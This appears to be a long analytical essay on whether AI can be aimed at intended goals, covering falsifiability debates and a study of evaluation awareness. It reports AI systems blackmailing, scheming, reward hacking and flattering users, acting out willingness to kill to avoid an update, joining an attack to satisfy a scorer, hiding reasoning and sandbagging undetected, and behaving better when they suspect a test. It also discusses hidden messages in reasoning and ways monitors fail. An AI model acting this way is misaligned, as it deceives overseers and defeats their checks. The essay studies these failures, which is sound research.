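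Developers would also have to ensure that the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. Commenters discussed guarding against hidden messages by having a second AI paraphrase the text before the model reads it again, which should remove any code while preserving the meaning. A sharp drop in performance after paraphrasing would suggest that the original wording had carried information beyond its plain meaning.

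### Following instructions instead of optimizing for a goal

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, replies to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks developers can aim for something easier than a perfect goal, though he grants that an AI optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world worth almost nothing to people.

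A toy calculation illustrates why. Suppose that ten things matter to people and that the value of the future is the product of the resources each one gets:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀

Resources start out evenly divided among ten things. The AI's goal is nearly right but leaves out the tenth, so the AI moves resources from the tenth to the other nine.

| Share of the tenth thing's resources that the AI moves | Value left, compared with the start |
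|---|---|
| 1% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 100% | 0% |

The error in the goal is the same in every row, and only the strength of the optimization changes.

Carlsmith's alternative is an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking power. It would judge its immediate action, much as an honest person refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead to five lies later. It may pursue a long-term outcome when told to, but it does so as part of following the instruction. Its motives can be somewhat strange without causing disaster. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ when it has a real chance to seize power, and the difference leads it to do something worse than behave oddly.

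Suppose, as an invented example, that AIs meet 10,000 such chances, schmonesty departs from honesty in 1% of them, and 1% of those departures lead to an attempt to take power. There would then be one attempt. Carlsmith thinks that if an occasional AI went rogue, people could use the many others to deal with it. The July attack is a reason to doubt this, because copies of a model share its motives and can fail together. About 700 agents joined the attack, although others refused.

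Carlsmith admits two further difficulties. An AI that won't lie may find a harmful route that involves no lies, and a list of forbidden actions will never be complete. Each prohibition also needs the right weight. Too little weight has the same result as too small a penalty in the failing test suite example. If the weight is infinite, the AI may become so obsessed with the tiny chance that some sentence counts as a lie that it is useless. Both difficulties get worse as the AI pursues its assigned outcome harder, so his approach works best for systems that don't need to be very tenacious.

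### The pressure to build tenacious agents

Many buyers will pay for tenacity. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day and a person needs one minute to approve each. The approvals take five hours, and a competitor who drops them saves most of a salary. Carlsmith says the reason he takes most seriously for expecting dangerous ambition is this kind of demand for AIs that tenaciously pursue real outcomes over long periods. Ruthenis adds that the big laboratories openly intend to build general intelligence and will move on from any method that can't reach it. He also doubts that safe but useful tools gain us time, because they speed up all research, including the research that leads to the dangerous systems, and he sees no reason why they should help safety more.

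Carlsmith replies that businesses want results within years and have little use for an AI that cares about the distant future. He adds that some important work, such as monitoring other AIs for suspicious behaviour, could go to AIs with only short-term aims, and that customers want an agent that obeys all its instructions, including the limits. Customer demand for obedience is a real incentive, as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but it only discourages faults that somebody notices. His point about businesses wanting results within years is less reassuring, since an agent told to build up a company over five years already has a reason to avoid being shut down in the second year.

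The mathematical results of 2026 relieve some of the pressure to build strong optimizers. But proofs, though hard to find, can be checked by a computer, and nobody is trying to prevent them. People will also want AIs to run companies and win wars, which involve opponents and results that take years to judge. Avoiding strong optimizers would also require nearly everyone to hold back. If ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

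### What remains of the aimability claim

If people can avoid building strong optimizers, the claim about a superintelligence trusted to shape the whole future may still be true, but it becomes mainly a reason not to build one. Carlsmith accepts that current methods aren't fit for building such a system, and he understands Yudkowsky and Soares to agree that an AI that accepts correction is the better target for now. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that project to fail too.

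The broadest version of the claim, that nobody can aim powerful cognition at anything, looks wrong for problems whose solutions a computer can check. OpenAI chose the problem about fluids, and its agents appear to have solved it. This result doesn't carry over to aims that nobody can state as a theorem.

The argument about aiming AI remains mostly convincing when applied to agents that must pursue an outcome for months, get past obstacles and still respect every limit people set. This version doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence, and companies are already trying to make and sell such agents. Current agents sometimes break explicit limits on much shorter tasks.

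## Whether the reply can be proved wrong

Anyone who sets chat models aside as the wrong kind of system could say the same about today's agents, and later about whatever replaces them. The reply is principled only if its defenders can say what would make them give it up. Philosophers of science have developed two useful tests for this.

### Popper and Lakatos

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to forbid something. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing the Sun would bend by a certain amount, and the astronomers who measured it during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which he thought could explain any human act. On Adler's account, feeling inferior could lead one man to push a child into the water to drown it, to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and another to jump in and save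 the child, to prove that he dares to rescue it.

Imre Lakatos thought Popper's test too strict, because scientists rarely drop a good theory over one bad result. They usually keep its core and change some assumption around it. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Lakatos called a change progressive if it predicted new facts and some of them turned out to be true. He called a line of research degenerating if its defenders only adjusted it to fit known facts.

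To pass Popper's test, the reply must rule out some behaviour by a system that people could build before a superintelligence. Under Lakatos's test, its defenders can set chat models aside if their reason for doing so also predicts something about the systems that come next.

### The charge by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu

In November 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, made a much broader charge than Barnett's earlier argument about GPT-4. They expect a theory about what training does to an AI's goals to predict something about the systems that exist now, though they don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that makes no prediction about existing systems "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and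 Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and afterwards always found the new evidence compatible with their theory.

The charge depends on AI developing gradually. Barnett and his co-founders compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. If AIs go through a stage like this, the effects of training on their goals should be visible then.

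They also object to the argument that a friendly chat model might have any number of motives. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence. They are right about that. But if the company dismissed everyone who didn't bring cookies, bringing them would be little evidence of generosity. Chat models are more like the staff of this second office, because developers train them heavily to be pleasant. Anyone who suspected poison there would still need a separate reason. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that their theory of training provides one, so it matters whether anybody can test that theory.

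The essay isn't quite consistent on this. It notes that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory predicts such plots, it is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. S.K., a LessWrong user who posted a point-by-point response, answers that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried to kill everyone would gain nothing. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it postpones the test until an AI could succeed.

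### Barnett and Kokotajlo

Barnett had made a similar complaint earlier, in a comment on MIRI's announcement of its communication strategy. He said Yudkowsky had answered that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way, which Barnett called a cop-out. A defender of MIRI gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Another participant replied that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where people will see it before then. The atom example supports Barnett's complaint, because physicists know the half-life from counting how many such atoms had decayed at intermediate times.

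Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress and holds a milder version of MIRI's view, argued in a post after discussing the matter with Barnett that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. Calling MIRI's theory unfalsifiable can only mean that it predicts the same observations as some rival, which is then just as unfalsifiable. If the pessimistic and optimistic theories make the same predictions until it is too late, that is unfortunate for everybody but doesn't make the pessimistic one less plausible. Kokotajlo would instead judge people by whether they look for points of disagreement and bet on them. He thought MIRI did this better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who work on AI risk.

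Another commenter denied the symmetry, arguing that waiting can never refute the theory that something will happen some day, whereas the theory that it will never happen could be refuted tomorrow. Kokotajlo replied that each day it doesn't happen is slight evidence against the first theory.

Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that a comet has a 2% chance of returning each year and that it will never return. After 35 years without the comet, the probability of the first theory has fallen from 50% to 33%, since 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49. It falls only because the theory included a rate. If its holder could move the expected date back every year, the comet's absence would not make the theory less likely.

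Kokotajlo is right that a theory can be hard to test and still true. But his symmetry argument helps MIRI only if MIRI has stated what it expects to happen and roughly when. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's own views unfalsifiable, because they came with detailed forecasts for the next several years. So people can hold much of MIRI's view in a testable form.

### Noisy evidence and six cases

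In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". They reason that developers trained these models over and over to act friendly, so friendliness reveals little about what drives them. On the same page they list six kinds of misbehaviour, and write that the cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts:

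- An early version of Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests.
- Nine of ten models in a scenario staged by Anthropic showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots fed users' delusions.

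They have a reason for treating good and bad behaviour differently. An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odder drives that usually coincide with helpfulness will act alike in ordinary conversations, so only unusual situations can distinguish them. This is sound as far as it goes, since misbehaviour can count for more than good behaviour that was expected anyway. The last case on the list is the strongest. ChatGPT condemns encouraging a psychotic person's delusions when asked in general terms, but it has done so itself in long conversations. This is a gap between knowing what people value and acting on it, and MIRI had said that acting on it was the hard part when Barnett raised GPT-4.

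However, the page warns that nobody knows how far lessons from language models will carry over to AIs smarter than people, since such AIs may rewrite themselves or use different algorithms. This uncertainty applies to bad behaviour as much as to good, because a model that schemes in a staged test may only be playing a role, just as it may be when it acts as a friendly assistant.

Yudkowsky and Soares do sometimes count evidence against themselves. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of the supplement, they discuss the finding by Betley and colleagues that models tuned to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis. They call this "a positive update, albeit a minor one", because it suggests that good traits may come as a bundle too. They argue that it matters little for superintelligence, because the model's idea of goodness is probably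 not quite real goodness, and a model can have the idea without being driven by it. If they had applied a similar discount to the six cases, those would have been minor updates too.

S.K. answers the objection that such misbehaviour is distinctly human by pointing out that a mild instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims seems to have been enough to make Grok declare itself MechaHitler, which almost no person would do. S.K. also mentions GPT-4o's spiral-obsessed persona. The supplement has better examples outside the famous six. Two models left to talk to each other drift into strange gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. These are hard to explain as copies of human conduct, though they may just be incompetence.

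Treating good and bad behaviour differently is therefore legitimate for concluding that today's training doesn't reliably produce the goal developers intended, since a handful of failures can refute the claim that it does. But those failures can't show what a superintelligence would want, or even how often models fail, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them from an enormous number of conversations and tests. One reader of the Mechanize essay suspected that the two men would have held the same view if none of the six failures had happened. If so, they shouldn't present the failures as successful predictions.

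### When defenders drew the line

The reply's defenders distinguished shallow patterns from real planning before ChatGPT became popular, which makes the reply much more credible than if they had invented the distinction afterwards. On 5 September 2021, about fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky had a long written debate with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, as "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and doubted that enlarging such a network would be enough to reach general intelligence. Ngo thought developers might build AIs that understood the world much better than people but were much less agentic, and he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for this. In another of their conversations that year, Ngo asked about GPT-3's shallow abilities, and Yudkowsky granted that they were some evidence for a rival view, which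 he associated with Dario Amodei.

The two men also discussed how to recognise a shallow system, which should fail on examples slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but not to find the area of a rectangle with those sides, but he admitted that OpenAI's coding model Codex had already shown otherwise. By this test, models that settle open mathematical problems are no longer shallow, and a defender who still calls them shallow needs another test.

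Those mathematical results are consistent with what Yudkowsky said in 2021, though. He told Ngo that a shallow mind with a huge memory and a deep search might prove a famous open conjecture, and that an excellent theorem-prover with little agency seemed much easier to build than an AI that did science. He was more cautious here than Ruthenis, who predicted two years later that language models would do nothing really interesting. But Yudkowsky also said that his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little", so results consistent with it do almost nothing to support it.

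In his logged discussion with Yudkowsky that November, Rohin Shah summarized the view that AIs need to reason about consequences and obstacles to make world-changing plans, and that "long lists of shallow heuristics" probably won't be enough. Shah expected the heuristics to become less shallow gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. METR's time horizons have grown along a fairly smooth curve, faster since 2024. So far this looks more like what Shah expected, though a sharp break could still come.

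In the same log, Yudkowsky and Ngo argue about whether Yudkowsky needed to make advance predictions. Yudkowsky compared his idea to probability theory and calculus, which nobody rejects for failing to predict Neptune. Ngo replied that he wanted predictions because he couldn't otherwise tell a clear concept from a suggestive metaphor. He said he would be in much the same position if George Soros told him that something followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. Ngo seems right, at least where people use the idea to decide which AIs count as evidence, because two people who apply it to the same AI should then reach the same verdict, and a metaphor doesn't guarantee that.

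In 2022, before ChatGPT, Soares described a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training but its good behaviour doesn't carry over. He imagined a company, OpenMind, that easily trains AIs to pursue objectives stated in English, accept shutdown and answer moral questions, and concludes that it got lucky. He expected AIs before the turn to keep improving on measures of alignment, creating a false sense of security.

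Soares anticipated the objection that his view was unfalsifiable. He named in advance some things he wouldn't count as evidence against it, partly so that he could refer back to the post when people "crow later". He admitted that, inconveniently, most of the warning evidence he expected had already arrived and sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might AIs that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He didn't specify the thresholds, but hoped he would know them when he saw them.

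So Barnett and his co-founders are wrong that Soares and Yudkowsky only ever explained chat models afterwards. But the distinction does come after GPT-3, and some of MIRI's earlier writing reads differently. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". By 2022, he agreed in a comment that AIs would learn a pretty good concept of what people want without much trouble. He also acknowledged that he might be reading the old genie argument "ahistorically". Because he wrote "safely" in 2016, the two statements may be consistent, but it looks as though MIRI's emphasis shifted to accommodate GPT-3. The later version correctly predicted pleasant chat models, but this supports it only a little, because people who think aiming is easy expected them too.

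### What each version forbids

| Version of the reply | What it forbids | What people have seen | Whether the line has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis: a different class of system | A language model with the training of 2023 that plots in secret or founds a new science | Neither, though models have made real discoveries | Yes, because developers changed the training and he gave no mark for the new boundary |
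| Soares: not strong enough yet | An AI that does long tasks without persistence | Persistence has grown with ability, mostly toward goals set in prompts | Unclear, because he never said where the sharp left turn begins |
| Byrnes: the wrong kind of training | Lasting good conduct in an AI that owes its abilities to outcomes | Cheating has gone up and down | No, but he still places today's agents mostly on the imitative side |

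Ruthenis's version ruled out many possible results when he proposed it, but it has become hard to test since developers changed how they train models. If he says that this change explains the discoveries, he has to accept that the agents' behavior is now evidence, or name some other property that the agents still lack.

Soares had to be more specific when a critic pressed him in the comments on *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 post by Soares and Bensinger. The critic complained that "nothing is in violation of your model until the end of days". If Soares predicted that powerful AIs would make plans they couldn't explain, the critic argued, then every language model that could explain its plans should count as evidence against him, unless he had been confident that weak models could do this. Soares answered that he didn't know how far language models would get,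 but doubted they could reach fully automatic programming or engineering. He said he would be surprised if tools like GitHub's Copilot improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter without help.

He also admitted that he lost "a few Bayes points each day" to his critic, whose model predicted each small step of progress more confidently, though he didn't think the ratios were large. But small losses add up. Suppose the critic had given each step a probability of 99% and Soares 97%. After a hundred such steps, the odds on Soares would have been multiplied by (0.97 / 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, and an observer who started at 50% would have dropped to about 11%. Real steps aren't independent, so the true loss would be smaller.

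Models have not reached the fully automatic programming that Soares doubted, but agents now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person days, and progress to this point met no obvious barrier. Soares could say that outcome-based training supplied what the language models of 2022 lacked, which would fit Yudkowsky's remark that larger networks wouldn't be enough. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that agents are now closer to strong optimizers, so their behaviour, good or bad, should count as stronger evidence. Someone who defends the forecast this way can't also dismiss the agents' good behaviour because they are only language models.

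Byrnes's boundary is the easiest to apply because it depends on how a system got its abilities, which developers know a lot about. He thought the cheating by reasoning models in 2025 supported his view. If it did, the improvement he later acknowledged should have counted against his view, at least slightly. But he estimates that imitation still supplies nearly all of a model's ability, and this protects his view from that evidence unless he says how much ability must come from other sources before good conduct would count against it.

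### The optimists' claims

Barnett and his co-founders write that "you do get what you train for". Their example is a person who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, and who will very probably condemn it too. S.K. objects that people who grow up with strict rules about extramarital sex often break them. The lending example shows that upbringing predicts what people will profess, but the dispute about AI is mostly about what it will do.

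The claim also has two meanings. If it means that a model learns whatever its training rewarded, it is nearly impossible to refute, because people can always look for some reward that explains the behaviour, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. If it means that a model learns what its developers intended, it implies that reward hacking won't happen, but Barnett and his co-founders list reward hacking among the most plausible risks.

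Their "human drives" theory has the same weakness. Blackmail, cheating and flattery all have human precedents, but so does nearly every kind of misconduct anyone could describe. They also set aside the strange behaviour that hostile users draw out with specially written prompts, because they see no reason to expect people to choose a superintelligence's inputs to break it. Much like the reply they criticise, this excludes inconvenient evidence because of the conditions that produced it. The exclusion may be right, though a company's agent will meet plenty of people who want to break it. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters named some behaviour that would count as alien.

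They also claim that developers make AIs safer by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them, and point out that OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If the claim is right, no serious fault should survive repeated repair. The evidence since then is mixed. Claude models seem to cheat less on impossible tasks than they did, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. An optimist can count the first result as a success for gradual repair, and can say the same of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because testing caught the fault. But if both better and worse models support the claim, no result could prove it wrong. It would need some limit, such as a number of model generations within which a known fault must disappear.

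Garriga-Alonso's version is easier to prove wrong, because he made a measurable claim that reward hacking was falling as reinforcement learning grew. METR's later result for GPT-5.6 Sol counts against him, though he can fairly answer that one model isn't a trend. He will have been wrong if the next few releases also cheat more, but Byrnes will have to explain the result if they cheat less.

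## What a system would have to show to count as evidence

If each side can decide after seeing the results whether a system was the right kind, defenders of the reply can dismiss the AIs that behave well, and optimists can dismiss the ones that don't. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree in advance on what qualifies a system, and then accept its behavior as evidence, whatever it turns out to be.

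### Five conditions

Each condition in the table addresses a reason someone has given for discounting chat models. The thresholds are rough, and people could reasonably choose others, as long as they do so before anyone knows how the system behaves.

| Condition | What testers look at | Threshold | Main way it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Success at long tasks with unfamiliar obstacles | Half of tasks that take a skilled person a month | The AI cheats, or people and programs around it do the planning |
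| Learning from outcomes | Success before and after outcome-based training | A gain of 10 bits | The earlier model fails only because it lacks practice with the tools |
| Steady target | What the AI pursues under different prompts and histories, and after reflection | The same target in 95% of settings | The AI repeats its recent behaviour, or only professes the target |
| Real temptation | What the AI could gain by breaking instructions | A copy trained to break them usually gets away with it and does better | The gain would attract only an AI with the goals that testers imagined |
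| Taking it as real | Signs that the AI suspects a test | The same conduct in matched real work | The AI suspects a test and doesn't mention it |

METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours, and a month of skilled work is about 160 hours, so nobody can measure reach properly yet. Testers have to invent the obstacles after training ends, because otherwise the AI may have practised getting round them. They also have to decide beforehand how to count cheating, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on that choice.

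Byrnes would want to know where the ability came from. Testers could compare the same model before and after outcome-based training and measure the gain as log₂(later success rate ÷ earlier success rate). A model that solved a task once in 2,000 attempts before that training and half the time afterwards has gained log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.0005) ≈ 10 bits. The model in Byrnes's made-up example gained 4.9 bits and would fail.

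Byrnes and Liron discussed two other ways to separate learning from imitation. Byrnes guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he would be. Liron proposed leaving a body of human knowledge out of the training data and testing whether a model could learn it anyway. Developers would also have to check whether a model was trained on text from an older, outcome-trained one. Such a model may seem to be imitating people when it has copied habits that the older model got from being selected for results.

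An AI that does whatever its current instructions say can count as having a steady target, provided it does so in every situation. If testers counted only fixed goals, such as making diamonds, they would exclude every obedient AI by definition, and no system that qualified could be evidence for the optimists.

The AI also has to keep its target after reflecting on its situation and motives. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a response to an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, Soares (2023) imagines an AI that has learned to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might use his habits of thought to notice that it isn't human, that strange beings want to use it, and that it should work out its own motives before helping them. People can test whether a system's target lasts by asking the system to reason at length about its situation and the conflicts among its rules,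 letting it keep its conclusions, and then watching its behavior for the next few weeks.

Good conduct is better evidence about a system's aims when the system has something to gain by disobeying, which a chat model writing a poem about a goldfish does not. To check that a system could have gotten away with breaking the rules, testers can train a copy of it to try. If the copy fails, the original's good conduct may only reflect a lack of skill.

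Someone who shares Soares's view can ignore the condition about outcomes, since Soares ties wanting to what a system can do. Most of these properties come in degrees, so a system that narrowly misses a threshold still provides some evidence. Once a system meets the thresholds, neither side can dismiss the result on the grounds that it came from the wrong kind of system.

### Whether models know they are in a test

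Testers currently have the most trouble with the last condition. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose a model believes it is being tested in 90% of the situations in a safety audit. It breaks the rules in 0.5% of those situations and in 5.5% of the ones it believes are real. The audit will find a rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, but the rate for real users will be 5.5%.

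Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this awareness in six models whose weights are public. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Subtracting the network's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on the other, and averaging over the pairs, gave them a direction, v̂, that points from "test" toward "real use". For any new prompt x, the score is

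s(x) = a(x) · v̂

where a(x) is the network's activity at the last token of the prompt. They then compared real conversations with questions from a test of honesty. At the best layer of every network, the score separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that if one picks a random test question and a random real conversation, the score ranks them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

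The models rarely mentioned a test. Another AI, GPT-5.4, rated 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness of a test) to 3 (changing strategy because of that awareness).

| Model | Answers with any sign of awareness |
|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% |

Nearly all of these cases were weak or ambiguous. The internal score also barely predicted which answers would contain remarks about testing. The correlation was at most 0.19, and for most models a random direction predicted them just as well. An auditor who discards the answers that mention a test therefore can't assume that the model took the situation as real in the others.

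The internal result needs some caution too. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, so a network might separate them without anything like the thought "this is a test". But when Heidari and colleagues shifted the activity of three of the models toward the "test" end, the models mentioned testing more, which suggests that the direction is related to awareness of being tested.

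Results for larger commercial models are similar. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models very rarely mentioned being in a test, but says they probably sometimes knew without saying so. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes this mostly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about testing too often for the results to be reliable.

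Researchers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that suppressing the internal signs of this awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. The result also fits a less comfortable reading, that the model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested, and its real conduct is somewhat worse than the tests indicate.

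Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware". The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and misbehaved because they were trying to satisfy its scorer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this oversight gaming, meaning that a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was supposed to measure.

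So pessimists also have to discount the attack somewhat, because it is strong evidence about what agents do for a score but weaker evidence about what the same agents would do in a job they believed was real.

### Scoring three systems

The table applies the five conditions to GPT-4 as a chat model in 2023, to a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and to GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

| Condition | 2023 chat model | 2025 coding agent | 2026 frontier agent |
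|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | No, a few minutes | No, about five hours | No, perhaps a work week |
| Learning from outcomes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Steady target | No, users could talk it out of its rules | Partly, within a task | Unknown |
| Real temptation | Hardly any | Yes, for small stakes such as passing a test | Yes, in simulated cyber work |
| Taking it as real | Unknown | Unknown | Doubtful in tests |

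Defenders of the reply were right to discount GPT-4 as evidence, because it clearly fails most of the conditions. They have much less reason to discount Astra. It misses the threshold for reach, but whether it meets most of the other conditions is uncertain because outsiders lack the measurements. OpenAI could measure how much Astra gained from outcome-based training by testing an earlier version.

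Published summaries tend to report a model's conduct with little about whether it had much to gain from misconduct or thought it was being watched. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports gains on long tasks and no new concerning alignment properties. A reader would also need to know about both conditions to judge how much weight to give these findings.

OpenAI went further by building a simulation from more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks are harder to recognise as a test than invented ones, and Hubinger recommends them for that reason in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He still expects models to detect them eventually, because past tasks always differ slightly from current ones.

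On 9 September the company added a warning to its card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, citing evaluation awareness as one reason. It also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. Because it was following instructions, this shows that Astra can evade detection, not that it wants to. But the ability makes it harder to establish that Astra takes a situation as real, because testers rely partly on what a model writes.

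### Results that would favour each side

The strongest evidence for the optimists would be a qualifying system that pursued a goal its developers had chosen arbitrarily, kept pursuing it despite new obstacles, and still stopped or changed course when they asked. An arbitrary goal is a better test than kindness because a model may have learned kindness from human writing without anyone doing much to aim it that way.

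Researchers have done something like this on a small scale. In work that Hubinger describes, they gave a model documents about an imaginary kind of AI that exploits the biases of the network that scores its answers. The documents listed this AI's habits. When the researchers trained the model to show some of the habits, it showed the others too. So they had installed an odd goal that carried over to behaviour they hadn't trained. The model didn't have to keep pursuing that goal through a month of setbacks, so the result is encouraging but concerns a system that would fail on reach.

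The strongest evidence for the pessimists would be a qualifying system whose goal was close to the intended one but wrong, with the difference showing only in unfamiliar conditions, especially if the system then resisted correction. It would show both things Soares predicts, persistence and the wrong target. Poor results from a system that couldn't do the task, or didn't understand the instructions, would support neither side.

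Trends that people had forecast would be more convincing than single cases. If optimists say that the rate of serious misconduct will halve with each generation of models that comes closer to qualifying, and it does, their forecast for the next generation deserves some trust. The same goes for pessimists who correctly forecast a rise. Hubinger wants researchers to get much better at this kind of prediction, because he expects developers to face systems whose behaviour they can no longer check directly.

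### One trial, from prediction to verdict

Suppose a developer trains an agent to run the stockroom of a bookshop, with the goal of having as many different titles on the shelves as a fixed budget allows. Few people have ever had exactly that goal, so the agent can't acquire it by playing a familiar character. The trial runs in 100 real shops for three months each. The owners have agreed to take part, and a limit on each shop's bank account caps the damage.

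A separate team first checks the five conditions, without access to any record of how the agent behaves. It finds that the agent succeeds at half of the month-long stock-keeping tasks, and that the version from before outcome-based training almost never succeeds. The agent describes and pursues the same goal under many prompts, including after it has spent a week reviewing its own rules. A copy trained to overspend does so without being caught in 80 of 100 practice runs and ends up with more titles. In a sample of ordinary shops outside the trial, agents behave as they do in the practice runs.

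Four things then happen in each shop. A supplier goes out of business, which is an ordinary obstacle. A wholesaler's website mistakenly lets the shop order beyond its budget. A printer offers thousands of cheap blank notebooks, each with a different title on the cover. These would suit an agent that had learned to seek different covers instead of different books. Halfway through, the owner tells the agent to stop buying and clear a third of the shelves. The team counts a departure whenever the agent overspends, stocks up on the notebooks, keeps buying after being told to stop, or hides what it did.

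Before the trial, an optimist predicts departures in 2% of shops and a pessimist predicts 10%. If k shops out of 100 have a departure, the evidence favours the optimist's forecast by a factor of

(0.02 / 0.10)ᵏ × (0.98 / 0.90)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

| Shops with a departure | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 3 | Optimist, by 31 to 1 |
| 4 | Optimist, by 5.7 to 1 |
| 5 | Neither |
| 6 | Pessimist, by 5.2 to 1 |
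| 7 | Pessimist, by 28 to 1 |

They agree that odds of 20 to 1 will decide the matter, so the optimist wins if there are three or fewer departures and the pessimist wins if there are seven or more. The count comes to three, so the optimist wins. Two agents overspent, and one bought the notebooks and described them to the owner as books.

The odds overstate the result somewhat, because 100 copies of one model share their motives and aren't 100 independent cases. Testing a second model from another company would add more evidence than running another hundred shops with the same one. The result also directly tests only the two forecasts. How much it should change the pessimist's view of whether AI can be aimed in general depends on how closely the pessimist had tied that view to the 10% forecast, so the two sides should settle that beforehand too. If the pessimist had also predicted 2%, the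 trial would have provided no evidence about their disagreement.

### What the disputants say would change their minds

Soares never specified the thresholds of ability he mentioned in 2022, but his response to Belrose and Pope explains why ordinary good behaviour doesn't persuade him. Suppose somebody has bred squirrels to reproduce well and sees no sign that they will invent birth control. This isn't substantial evidence about what they would do if they were smarter, because nobody should expect a squirrel to invent birth control. The argument is sound for squirrels, but it needs some account of how smart an animal has to be before its failure to invent birth control counts as evidence. The condition about reach is an attempt to supply one.

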